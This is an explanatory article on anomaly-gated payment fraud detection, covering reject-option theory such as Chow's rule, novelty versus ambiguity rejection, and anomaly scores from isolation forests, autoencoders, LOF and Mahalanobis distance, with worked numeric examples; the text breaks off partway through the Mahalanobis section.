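# Anomaly-gated fraud detection: when a classifier's decision is withheld for manual review

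## How the arrangement works and the argument for it

Anomaly-gated fraud detection divides payment decisions between a machine-learning model and human analysts. The model, called a classifier, approves or declines most transactions by itself. A second model measures how unusual each transaction is, and when that measure passes a set limit, the system sends the transaction to an analyst instead of deciding automatically. A classifier learns from past fraud, so its decision may be unreliable when a transaction is unlike anything in its training data. The hope is that an analyst will judge such cases better.

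Card issuers already mix automatic and human decisions. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, lists five layers of control: security checks at the terminal, hand-written blocking rules, hand-written scoring rules, a classifier, and investigators who check the alerts. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar division of labour in web security, where a fast model settles most requests and escalates the rest. An anomaly gate changes the criterion for sending a case to a person. The arrangement seems to have no founding paper, and its parts come from separate lines of work. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may abstain from a prediction, traces the study of abstention back to at least 1970. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the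 isolation forest, a common anomaly detector, in 2008.

### The parts

Engineers train a fraud classifier on past transactions labeled fraudulent or legitimate. For each new transaction, the classifier outputs a fraud probability. The system declines the transaction if this probability is at or above a decision threshold and approves it otherwise.

Genuine transactions far outnumber frauds. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues list this class imbalance among the main difficulties of the field, along with drift (customers' habits and fraudsters' methods both change) and the small number of transactions that investigators check promptly. Class imbalance makes plain accuracy nearly useless as a measure, because if 2 in 1,000 transactions are fraudulent, a system that approves everything is right 99.8% of the time. Two more useful measures are recall, the share of all frauds that the system declines,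 and precision, the share of declined transactions that are fraudulent. Unless the classifier is perfect, raising recall means more false positives, which are legitimate transactions treated as fraud. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* discusses this trade-off.

An anomaly score measures how much a transaction differs from a set of reference transactions, not whether it is fraudulent. One common source is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each transaction into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. After training on ordinary transactions, it reconstructs ordinary ones well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. An isolation forest instead splits the data repeatedly at random and gives high scores to transactions that take few splits to separate from the rest.

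Neither kind of score has a natural cutoff between usual and unusual, so the operator sets one by rank. The operator scores a calibration set of transactions kept out of training, then finds the value below which a chosen percentage of the scores fall. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), this percentile cutoff is the 99.5th percentile of autoencoder error among validation transactions that were not laundering. The choice of percentile determines how many alerts need review and need not be an estimate of how many anomalies exist. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) makes this explicit with a 95th percentile cutoff that gives roughly 57 alerts per service day, which an operator can look through.

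Manual review is a decision by a human fraud analyst to approve or reject a withheld case. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook, investigators call the cardholder, label the transaction genuine or fraudulent, and return the label to the system. The work is long and tedious, so they can check only a few alerts per day, and the number they can manage is the review budget. A payment can go through before its case is reviewed. The payments company Stripe offers merchants a review queue, and according to its *Review payments*, most payments in the queue have already gone through, unless the merchant has chosen to capture the money later. The reviewer can approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and report it as fraud.

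### One transaction and two versions of the rule

Suppose a cardholder who has bought groceries and train tickets for two years now pays 900 euros for power tools at four in the morning from a new phone. The system turns the payment into a row of numbers: the amount, the hour, the type of merchant, the time since the last purchase, and the account's average spending. The classifier computes a fraud probability of 0.04 from this row. This is below the decision threshold of 0.50, so the classifier alone would let the payment through. But the anomaly model scores the same row 0.71, above its cutoff of 0.66, so the gate withholds the payment despite the classifier's approval. An analyst then looks at the account's history, perhaps phones the cardholder, and decides whether to let the payment through.

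In pseudocode, the rule with a gate on every transaction is:

```
p = fraud_probability(x)     # classifier
a = anomaly_score(x)         # second model

if a > cutoff:               send x to manual review
else if p >= threshold:      decline x
else:                        approve x
```

The alternative is to gate only the transactions that the classifier would approve:

```
if p >= threshold:           decline x
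else if a > cutoff:          send x to manual review
else:                        approve x
```

The anomaly gate can apply to every transaction or only to those the classifier would approve. The two versions differ only in the order of the tests, which matters when a transaction has both a high fraud probability and a high anomaly score. Such a transaction goes to an analyst if the gate covers every transaction, but is declined automatically if the gate covers only would-be approvals.

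A gate on every transaction is what Hendrickx and colleagues call a "separated rejector", a filter that works without any information from the predictor. They say that an operator can add it to an existing classifier of any type, that it is simple to run, and that the reason for each abstention is clear. However, because it ignores the predictor, it cannot learn where the predictor goes wrong. A gate on would-be approvals barely qualifies as a "dependent rejector", which uses the predictor's output, because it uses only the verdict, approve or decline, and not the probability behind it.

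If the gate covers every transaction, an analyst can approve an unusual but honest customer whom the classifier would have rejected, but can also approve a fraud that the classifier would have stopped. If the gate covers only would-be approvals, analysts can do neither, and can only add rejections to those the classifier has already made.

### An invented example

This example uses invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic, and assumes that the classifier declines no legitimate transactions. A payment firm handles 100,000 transactions a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its classifier declines 150 of the frauds. The cutoff is the 99th percentile of legitimate transactions' anomaly scores, so the gate withholds 998 (1%) of the 99,800 legitimate transactions. The scores of 60 of the 150 caught frauds and 20 of the 50 missed ones also exceed the cutoff.

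| Transactions in the invented day | Number | Withheld by a gate on every transaction | Withheld by a gate on would-be approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 99,800 | 998 | 998 |
| Frauds the classifier would decline | 150 | 60 | 0 |
| Frauds the classifier would approve | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,078 | 1,018 |

The classifier alone has a recall of 75% and, because of the simplification, a precision of 100%. About one withheld case in 13 is a fraud if the gate applies to every transaction, and about one in 51 if it applies only to would-be approvals, because the frauds that the classifier catches then don't reach the analysts. If analysts decided every case correctly, both versions would stop 170 frauds instead of 150, and 30 would still pass without manual review. If analysts make mistakes, a gate on every transaction has an added risk, because they might approve some of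 the 60 withheld frauds that the classifier would have declined.

In this example, the gate withholds 40% of frauds and 1% of legitimate transactions, so unusualness is a strong sign of fraud. But the gate withholds the same share of the frauds the classifier catches as of those it misses. The anomaly score therefore helps identify fraud in general but does not distinguish the frauds the classifier misses from those it catches.

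The assumed fraud rate of 0.2% is a share of the number of transactions. Fraud can be a much smaller share of the value of payments. The European banking regulator, EBA (2025), put it at around 0.002% of the total value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024.

### Three arrangements that resemble it

Several fraud systems contain an anomaly score, or human review, or both, without being gated in this sense.

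The simplest alternative is to give the anomaly score to the classifier as another input. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested this on PaySim, a synthetic set of 6,362,620 mobile-money transactions of which 0.129% are fraudulent. He trained a small autoencoder on legitimate transactions and added its reconstruction error to the inputs of a classifier built from 300 decision trees. Average Precision, which measures how well a model ranks frauds above legitimate transactions across all thresholds, barely changed, from 0.7677 without the anomaly score to 0.7662 with it. Among the transactions that the original classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.0138, but that group held only 184 frauds, and the comparison used a single random split of the data. A classifier given the anomaly score learns from labelled fraud how much weight to put on it,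 and may learn to put almost none. A gate fixes the effect of a high score in advance, regardless of the labels. The PaySim test therefore measures what the score adds to the classifier's ranking, but not how an analyst would judge the unusual cases.

Another design uses anomaly detection as a filter before the classifier, passing on only transactions that look unusual. Moradi, Tarif and Homaei (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Supply Chain Fraud Detection with Unsupervised Pre-Filtering*, applied it to 180,519 supply-chain transactions with a fraud rate of 1.5%. They scored every transaction with an isolation forest, set a cutoff at the mean score plus 1.5 standard deviations, and kept the unlabelled transactions at or above it as candidates. A support vector machine, which separates two classes by a boundary with a wide margin, then labelled the candidates, added its most confident labels to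 its own training data, and repeated the process. They report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.817, against 0.756 for a similar classifier with no filter. The two classifiers also handled confidence thresholds differently, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the filter. The paper also reports that 2.9% of legitimate transactions raise a false alarm, but at a fraud rate of 1.5%, its precision of 0.856 and recall of 0.782 imply about 0.2%.

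A filter of this kind sends unusual transactions to the classifier, while a gate sends them to manual review instead. The difference matters for fraud that looks ordinary. In the invented example, 120 of the 200 frauds fall below the cutoff. A filter at that cutoff would drop all 120, including 90 that the classifier would have declined. With a gate, the classifier still decides those 120 cases and catches the 90. Moradi and colleagues say their method may do poorly on fraud that does not look anomalous. An anomaly score can also serve as both a filter and an input. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026), which covers abuse of security products rather than payments, an isolation forest discards the events that look normal, and its score for the rest becomes an input to the final risk score.

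The third neighbour, review of middling scores, is the easiest to confuse with a gate because it also sends some transactions to people, but here the classifier's own fraud probability selects them. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) sets two thresholds: approve if the score is at or below the lower one, block if it is at or above the upper one, and review everything in between. Stripe's default settings are similar. *Transaction risk prevention* describes Stripe's scale from 0 to 99, on which a score of 75 or more is high risk and the payment is blocked. A score from 65 to 74 is elevated risk, and the system allows the payment but, on some plans, can place it in the merchant's review queue. The reviewer need not be human. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a language-model agent built at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to handle the high-risk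 or ambiguous cases that remain after a conventional classifier and its rules have been applied.

Middling-score review derives from Chow's rule of 1970, under which a classifier abstains when its most probable answer is not probable enough. This kind of review would not have stopped the payment for power tools, because a fraud probability of 0.04 is far from the middle of the range. The system would have approved the payment however odd the purchase was for that account. An anomaly gate is meant to withhold the decision in such cases.

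Real systems mix these methods. *ARMS* (2020) describes a classifier followed by a list of rules that accept or decline a transaction or raise an alert. A rule may use the fraud probability, details of the transaction, or both. Stripe suggests that merchants might review payments that come from outside their country, exceed a certain amount, or have an email address from an unusual domain. These are hand-written tests for unusual payments, and an anomaly score tests for the same thing using many features at once.

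### The argument in five premises

The case for the arrangement rests on five claims:

1. The classifier errs on unfamiliar transactions without showing doubt: its fraud probability is far from the threshold and wrong.
2. The anomaly score ranks those transactions high.
3. The percentile cutoff keeps the number of withheld cases within the review budget.
4. Someone who chooses the details of a transaction in order to manipulate the system cannot cheaply satisfy the classifier and the gate together.
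5. Analysts decide withheld cases better than the classifier would, and in time for the decision to matter.

The conclusion is that the system loses less than the classifier alone would, or less than it would with some other use of the same reviews. "Loss" here covers missed fraud and also the cost of turning away or delaying honest customers. Write W for the set of withheld cases, C(i) for the expected loss on case i if the classifier decides it, A(i) for the expected loss if an analyst does, and r for the cost of one review. The gate beats the classifier alone when

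sum over i in W of [ C(i) − A(i) ] > r × (number of cases in W).

Some cases have a large C(i) (premise 1), and those cases fall in W (premise 2). The size of W is capped (premise 3), which also limits the cost on the right-hand side. A(i) is smaller than C(i) (premise 5). Premise 4 is needed because W can change. Fraudsters may learn of the gate and alter their transactions until they fall outside W.

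The gate improves on the classifier alone if the reviews save more than they cost, but it is harder to show that the gate is the best use of those reviews, because its selection must save more than a different selection of equal size. In the invented example, a firm with a gate on would-be approvals pays for 1,018 reviews a day. It could instead review the 1,018 would-be approvals with the highest fraud probabilities. The gate's selection, which contains 20 frauds, is better only if reviewing it prevents more loss than reviewing that list would.

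## Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases: two reasons to withhold a decision

According to premise 1, a classifier can give an unfamiliar transaction a confident score that is wrong. If such errors always came with middling scores, a payment firm could catch them by reviewing those scores and would not need an anomaly score. C. K. Chow worked out when reviewing only middling scores is the best policy, but his result depends on an assumption that can fail for unfamiliar transactions.

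### Chow's rule

In this literature, "rejection" means withholding a machine's decision, not declining a payment. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers in machine character recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits his 1970 paper with the cost-based model of rejection, whose aim is to minimize expected loss.

Suppose that an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and a correct decision costs nothing. Let q be the probability of the most likely class. If the system picks that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost of deciding is also 1 − q. Rejecting costs c. The cheaper option is to reject when 1 − q > c, which is the same as

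q < 1 − c.

This rule minimizes expected cost because it chooses the option with the lower expected cost for each transaction. With two classes, q is always at least 0.5, so the rule never rejects if c is 0.5 or more.

With c = 0.1, the system withholds a decision when q is below 0.9, meaning that the fraud probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. Such a range is called a score band. For a payment with a fraud probability of 0.30, the expected cost is 0.30 for approval, 0.70 for a decline and 0.10 for a review, so the payment goes to an analyst. For the power tools in the earlier example, approval has the lowest expected cost, at 0.04.

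The band moves if the two errors have different costs. If a missed fraud costs 10 and a wrongful decline still costs 1, review is cheapest between 0.01 and 0.9. The power tools purchase now falls inside the band, but so does every other payment scored in that range, however ordinary. A firm can always widen the band to include a particular payment, but it can't use a band to treat two payments with the same score differently.

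Chow's rule uses only the classifier's score, so it can make the wrong choice when the score is wrong. Suppose the classifier scores 100 payments at 0.04, either kind of error costs 1, and each review costs 0.1. If the score is right, approving all the payments costs 4 on average and reviewing them all costs 10, so the rule approves them. If 40 of the payments are in fact fraudulent, approving them all costs 40, but the rule still approves them because their scores are the same.

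*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues also consider the rule inappropriate for probabilities estimated from data, and in practice all of them are. They prefer Tortorella's method (2000), which sets the thresholds from the classifier's measured rates of true and false positives. Both remedies need labelled cases to measure how inaccurate the scores are. There are no such cases for a kind of transaction that has never occurred, and the thresholds still apply to the same faulty score.

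### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two grounds for rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the true relation between a transaction's features and its class, even with more data of the same kind. This can happen because legitimate and fraudulent payments look the same in the recorded features, or because the model is too simple to represent the real boundary between them, such as a linear model when the boundary is curved.

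Novelty rejection, which Dubuisson and Masson (1993) called distance rejection, withholds a decision on a case that is too unlike the training examples. According to the survey, such a case can arise because the training set never covered the situation, someone built the case to mislead the classifier, a sensor broke, or conditions changed after training. The survey cites work on novelty rejection from as early as 1985.

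The table puts one invented payment in each combination, with "sure" meaning a fraud probability outside the band from 0.1 to 0.9.

| | Familiar transaction | Unfamiliar transaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier sure** | Groceries for 60 euros at the cardholder's usual shop; fraud probability 0.001. Neither rule withholds it. | Power tools for 900 euros at four in the morning from a new phone; fraud probability 0.04. Only the anomaly gate withholds it. |
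| **Classifier unsure** | A 700-euro phone sent to a new address, like many past orders, both honest and fraudulent; fraud probability 0.40. Only the score band withholds it. | Gift cards for 3,000 euros from a week-old foreign shop, on an account that has never paid abroad; fraud probability 0.55. Both rules withhold it. |

A score band covers the bottom row, and an anomaly gate covers the right-hand column. Together they miss only the top left cell, where most transactions belong. Some fraud belongs there too, including fraud that imitates ordinary spending and fraud that nobody has noticed. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2025), in *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection*, count every account that has not raised an alarm as honest, though they concede that some may be fraudulent. If undetected fraud of one type is common in the training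 data, the classifier learns to classify it as legitimate and the anomaly model learns to treat it as normal.

The gate's distinctive contribution is in the top right cell. The classifier can still be right about purchases there, since many odd purchases are honest and it may have good reason to approve them. Premise 1 requires errors to be more common in that cell than the score implies.

A separated rejector, such as a gate on every transaction, is typically used only to detect novel cases, because to find ambiguous ones it would have to reproduce the classifier's behaviour without access to the classifier. A score band is a dependent rejector and can find ambiguous cases, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the confidence measure it uses. The survey also describes an integrated rejector, a single model that learns to approve, decline or withhold. Because it learns to classify and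 to withhold at the same time, it can disregard examples that it will withhold anyway and fit the others better. This approach requires a new model and often a new training algorithm.

### A score band in practice

Guéneau and colleagues detect money laundering by applying two thresholds to a classifier's fraud score. They classify whole accounts, each described by three months of transactions. A neural network turns each account's transaction sequence into a list of numbers, from which a logistic regression computes a score between 0 and 1. They clear accounts below the low threshold, declare those above the high threshold fraudulent so that analysts can concentrate on them, and leave those in between undecided.

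The thresholds come from tolerated error rates, whereas Chow's rule derives them from costs. The operator chooses what share of cleared accounts may be fraudulent and what share of flagged accounts may be honest. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, then finds the thresholds that clear and flag as many accounts as possible within those limits.

About 5% of the test accounts were fraudulent. When up to 1% of the cleared accounts could be fraudulent, two versions of the model cleared 54% and 59% of the honest accounts. When up to 40% of the flagged accounts could be honest, they found 20% and 23% of the fraudulent ones, and with a 10% limit they found almost none. If error rates reached the 1% and 40% limits, more than two-fifths of all accounts would fall between the thresholds, and analysts would have to review them. Better features reduce the number of ambiguous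 accounts. Models that received summary figures, such as average payments, instead of the full sequence of transactions could not meet the 1% limit.

Neither threshold accounts for how familiar a case is. The procedure sets the low threshold by comparing each account's score with the scores of known fraudulent accounts. It therefore clears a new kind of laundering that scores below all of them. The 1% limit doesn't protect against this, because the known cases can't be used to predict how the new kind will score.

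### Why a classifier can be sure far from its data

A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort transactions into groups, called leaves, and gives every transaction in a leaf the same fraud probability. Suppose one leaf holds payments of more than 200 euros to hardware shops from accounts over a year old. In training, 1,000 payments reached this leaf, all below 1,500 euros, and 10 were fraudulent, so its fraud probability is 0.01. A payment of 40,000 euros to a hardware shop from such an account also gets 0.01, because the leaf has no upper limit on the amount. Nothing in the training data led the algorithm to add one. Classifiers made of many trees add up or average the values of such leaves, so their output also stops changing once the amount is above the highest split.

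A logistic model can become more confident as it moves away from its data. It computes a weighted sum of the features, the log-odds of fraud, and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose that the only feature is the age of the account, and that the fitted formula is

log-odds = −2 − 0.5 × age in years.

In this example, the oldest account in the training data is four years old, and the model assigns an account of that age a fraud probability of 0.018. For a ten-year-old account, the log-odds are −7 and the probability is 0.0009. A thief who takes over a dormant ten-year-old account therefore gets a lower fraud probability than any customer in the training data, because the model extends a trend that nobody has checked beyond year four.

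Hendrickx and colleagues give the general reason. Logistic regression, decision trees and standard neural networks are discriminative models. They estimate the probability of each class given the features, P(Y|X), but not how common the features are, P(X). Nobody can tell from P(Y|X) alone whether the training data behind a fraud probability of 0.01 included a million similar payments or none. The survey also describes a method for support vector machines, a type of classifier, that rejects cases unusually far from the decision boundary, even though the classifier is most sure of those cases.

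These examples show that a classifier can be confident and wrong. How often this happens depends on the classifier and the fraud, and measuring it requires experiments that leave whole types of attack out of training.

### Would better uncertainty estimates make the gate unnecessary?

Calibrating the classifier's scores does not remove the need for a second model, because scores that are accurate on average can still be wrong for unfamiliar transactions. Calibration is a common way to correct crude probabilities. It adjusts the scores until, for example, 4% of transactions scored 0.04 are fraudulent. Suppose 10,000 payments are scored 0.04 and 400 of them are fraudulent. If 100 of the payments are unfamiliar and 40 of those are frauds, the other 9,900 contain 360 frauds, or 3.6%. The score matches the fraud rate across all 10,000 payments but understates the rate among the unfamiliar ones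 by a factor of ten.

Even exact probabilities may not be enough if they describe only the training distribution. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove this for a setting in which one class is missing from training. In an invented example, 19% of payments with certain features are legitimate, 1% are a known type of fraud, and 80% are a new type. A classifier built before the new type appeared was trained only on the first two groups, in which 19 out of 20 payments were legitimate. It assigns such a payment a 95% probability of being legitimate, which is exactly right for the old data. With c = 0.1, Chow's rule approves the payment, although 81% of such payments are now fraudulent.

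The missing class has inflated the classifier's confidence from 0.19 to 0.95. Narasimhan and colleagues show that in this setting the best rule withholds a case when confidence is too *high* relative to its value under the full distribution, which reverses Chow's rule. They also show that for some distributions, every fixed confidence threshold disagrees with the best rule. They prove that confidence can fail, but not how often it does. In the same paper, they call confidence a remarkably effective baseline for detecting out-of-distribution cases.

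Another proposed fix is an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as a sign of ambiguity. It can also reveal unfamiliar cases if the members extrapolate differently, but members of the same type trained on similar data may extrapolate alike. For example, if several logistic models give account age weights from −0.4 to −0.6, their fraud probabilities for the ten-year-old account range from 0.0025 to 0.0003, and they all approve.

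The objection is sound for some models. A Gaussian process gives a variance with each prediction, and a high variance can signal a novel case. A model of the joint distribution of features and classes, P(X,Y), also supports both kinds of rejection, though according to the survey such models are hard to estimate when there are many features. A firm with a good model of either type may not need a separate gate, because its classifier already indicates how familiar a case is. Most fraud classifiers don't supply that information, so the system needs another source for it.

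### Rules that combine both grounds

The simplest way to combine the band and the gate is to withhold a decision if either one applies. Hendrickx and colleagues note that this "or" rule hides the reason when both apply. If analysts need to know whether a case is ambiguous or unfamiliar, the system has to apply the tests in a deliberate order.

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for a stream that mixes ordinary cases with out-of-distribution ones. Let q again be the probability of the most likely class, now according to the training distribution. Let R be the density of out-of-distribution cases at this point divided by the density of training cases, so that R is high where outsiders are relatively common. The rule withholds when

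(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − q) + c_out × R > c_in.

Here c_in is the penalty for withholding an ordinary case, c_out is the penalty for letting an outsider through, and the remaining weight is the penalty for an error on an ordinary case. If c_out is zero, the rule becomes Chow's rule, with c equal to c_in / (1 − c_in). If c_in and c_out sum to 1, the rule depends only on R and is a pure novelty test. The rule always withholds where the training density is zero.

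Because the rule adds the scores for ambiguity and novelty, it can withhold a decision when neither score would be high enough alone. If both costs are 0.1, a payment with a fraud probability of 0.08 and an R of 0.5 gets 0.064 for ambiguity and 0.05 for novelty. Each score is below 0.1, but their sum, 0.114, is above it. An "or" rule with a limit of 0.1 on each score would have approved the payment.

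R is difficult to determine because nobody knows the distribution of cases that have not yet appeared. The practical version of the rule therefore replaces R with an ordinary out-of-distribution score. Using a score that reflects only how rare a transaction is in the training data amounts to assuming that outsiders are equally likely everywhere. That assumption is wrong for fraud. Guéneau and colleagues point out that money launderers imitate legal behaviour, so many of their transactions resemble common, legitimate ones.

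Narasimhan and colleagues tested the practical version on images, with equal numbers of ordinary and out-of-distribution pictures. They measured the loss from the remaining errors at different rates of abstention. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, adding a score based on the size of the network's internal representation gave better results than confidence alone on every out-of-distribution set. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, adding the same type of score gave worse results than confidence alone on all eight out-of-distribution sets. A different score improved results on five of the eight and worsened them on three. Adding a weak anomaly score can thus be worse than using confidence alone, and the harm would be greater in payments, where out-of-distribution cases presumably make up far less than half of the total.

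Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use conformal prediction to build a rule with a guaranteed error rate. For each of the two labels, the method tests whether the transaction with that label would be too unlike past examples, and it keeps the labels that pass. The operator sets ε, the probability that the true label fails the test. If one label remains, the system accepts it. If both remain, the case is ambiguous, and if neither remains, it is novel.

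The error rate among accepted cases follows from simple accounting. An empty set is always an error, because the true label is not in it, and a set with both labels never is. All other errors must come from sets with one label, so

error rate among accepted cases = (ε − P(empty)) / P(one label).

Suppose ε is 0.05 and, of 10,000 transactions, 200 get an empty set, 800 get both labels and 9,000 get a single label. The method makes about 500 errors. The empty sets account for 200 of them, which leaves about 300 among the 9,000 accepted cases, or about 3.3%.

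This guarantee is weak for fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, the 10,000 transactions contain only 20 frauds, so the system could approve all 20 and stay within its 300 errors. A variant of the method addresses this by setting a separate ε for each class. The guarantee also assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the examples is equally probable. Drift and new types of fraud break that assumption. The exact formula also requires each true label to arrive before the next prediction, but fraud labels often come late. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give an adjusted version for models that do not update after every prediction.

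Whether the method detects unfamiliar cases depends on how it measures strangeness. In one experiment, on a set of 1,055 chemical compounds, the measure was the distance to the nearest past example with the same label. A case far from all past examples then looks strange under both labels and gets an empty set. However, with this measure the method rejected at least about 60% of cases at every setting. If the operator instead derives strangeness from the classifier's own probabilities, a case looks normal under any label to which the classifier gives a high probability. The power tools would then get the single label "legitimate", and the system would approve them, as Chow's rule does.

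## How an anomaly score is computed

Four scoring methods are common, and each measures unusualness differently. An isolation forest scores a payment by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that tries to rebuild the payment, and the score is based on how badly it does so. Neighbour methods measure how far away the most similar payments are, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far a payment lies from the average. A payment can be unusual by one measure and ordinary by another, so the choice of method partly determines which cases reach an analyst.

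### Isolation forest

To build one tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of reference transactions. It picks a feature at random, such as the amount, then a random value within that feature's range, and splits the sample there. It keeps splitting each part this way until the part contains only one transaction or only identical ones, or the tree reaches a height limit. Moradi and colleagues used 100 trees, each built from 256 transactions, which are common settings.

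To score a new payment, the algorithm runs it down every tree and counts the cuts along its path. If a tree stopped while several transactions were still together, the algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts still needed. In an illustration from 2008 that a University of Bucharest lecture reprints, it takes 12 random cuts to isolate an ordinary point and 4 to isolate an anomaly. The score is

s(x) = 2^(−E(h) / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n.

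Here E(h) is the payment's average path length over all trees, n is the sample size, and H(n−1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n−1). c(n) is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree with n entries, used here as a typical path length. For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so c(n) is about 10.25. A payment with an average path of 5 cuts, like the one for power tools in the earlier example, scores 0.71. A payment with an average path of 12 scores 0.44, and one with an average path equal to c(n) scores exactly 0.5.

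*Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, by Liu, Ting and Zhou, describes anomalies as "few and different", and its method finds them without measuring distance or density. Building each tree from a small sample also helps when anomalies come in groups. Suppose 100 nearly identical frauds are among 100,000 reference transactions. A tree built from all the data would need many cuts to separate one fraud from the others, which would make each harder to detect, an effect known as masking. A random sample of 256 transactions contains two or more of these frauds only about 3% of the time, so in most trees a payment of this kind is still easy to isolate.

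Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method is effective at finding points that are geometrically isolated within a finite sample. But some odd payments are not isolated on any one feature. Suppose many payments are large and many accounts usually spend little, but low-spending accounts rarely make large payments. A 900-euro payment from an account that averages 20 euros then has an ordinary value on each feature, so no single cut separates it from the other payments. Isolating it takes more cuts, which lowers its anomaly score, so the gate could miss it.

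*Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) addresses this with sloped cuts that involve several features at once. These also remove a bias in the scores caused by cutting only parallel to the axes. Sloped cuts are still straight, however, and *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) argues that they miss anomalies that appear only in more complex combinations of features.

### Reconstruction error

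Engineers usually standardise the features before training an autoencoder. They subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns a payment x into a short list of numbers called the code. The second half, the decoder, turns the code into a reconstruction x̂. With d features, the score is the mean squared error:

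error(x) = (1/d) × sum over j of (x_j − x̂_j)².

Suppose the three features are the amount, the time since the last purchase and the distance from home. A payment has the values (4.0, −0.1, 3.0), and the network rebuilds it as (1.5, 0.2, 1.0). The differences are 2.5, −0.3 and 2.0, their squares are 6.25, 0.09 and 4.00, and the mean of the squares is about 3.45. The amount contributes 60% of the sum of the squares, so an analyst can start by checking the amount.

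Whether 3.45 is high depends on the network and the data. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Autoencoders and anomaly detection*, a tutorial on simulated card payments, the average error was 0.93 before training and 0.00008 after. The average error for frauds was about 27 times that for genuine payments, but this does not show how many individual frauds stood out.

An autoencoder gives a high anomaly score to a payment that breaks the patterns it has learned, but it may give a low score to one that continues a pattern far beyond the reference data. For example, the payment amount and the account's usual amount, both standardised, normally rise together. A network whose code is a single number might store their average and rebuild both features as that average. It would then rebuild a payment at (2, −2), a large amount from an account that usually spends little, as (0, 0), with an error of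 4. It would rebuild a payment at (8, 8) with an error of 0, even if no reference payment came close to that size.

*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) found the same weakness with images of handwritten digits. Autoencoders trained on one digit sometimes rebuilt other digits with less error than many examples of the digit they were trained on. Lengthening the code doesn't reliably fix this, because a code with at least as many numbers as the input can let the network copy anything. The Handbook's autoencoder has a code of 20 numbers for 15 features, so compression can't explain why frauds still stood out. They presumably did because the training data contained few payments like them.

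### Distance to neighbours

The simplest neighbour score, called k nearest neighbours, is the distance from a payment to its kth nearest reference payment, where k is a number such as 20. A payment is unusual if few others are close to it. The method applies the same standard of closeness to all payments, so it works less well when some kinds of payment vary more than others.

Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, illustrate the problem with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a dense cluster, and a stray point just outside the dense one. A distance limit short enough to flag the stray point also flags the loose cluster. Their local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It takes four steps:

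1. For each point o, find k-distance(o), the distance to its kth nearest neighbour.
2. For a point p and a neighbour o, set reach(p, o) = max(k-distance(o), d(p, o)), where d is the ordinary distance. This prevents chance differences between very close points from affecting the result.
3. Compute the local density of p as 1 divided by the average of reach(p, o) over its k nearest neighbours.
4. LOF(p) is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of p.

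A point deep inside a cluster has a LOF of about 1. Suppose payments at a kiosk have an average reach of 0.50 euros, except for one payment of 25 euros, which has an average reach of 20 euros. Its density is 0.05 and its neighbours' density is 2, so its LOF is 40. At a jeweller's where all payments have an average reach of 20 euros, the LOF is 1. A k-nearest-neighbour score would be about 20 for both the 25-euro kiosk payment and a payment at the jeweller's, so a cutoff high enough to avoid flagging the jewellery payment would also miss the kiosk payment.

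In LOF, a payment with at least k exact copies, such as a fixed-price subscription, can have an average reach of zero and therefore an infinite density. To avoid this, Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions.

Both neighbour methods can miss a fraud that resembles undetected frauds in the reference data. If the data contain 50 near-copies of a fraud and k is 20, the next copy has 20 very close neighbours and looks normal. Searching for neighbours can also be slow. Sattarov, Baudisch and Steinbuß (2026) tested anomaly detectors on 16.8 million loan records in *AnoMATE*, a technical report from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. LOF had not finished after 24 hours.

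### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a payment is from the average, taking into account how the features vary together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here μ is the list of feature means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread of each feature and the relationships between them. For two standardised features a and b with a correlation of 0.9, the formula becomes

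D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

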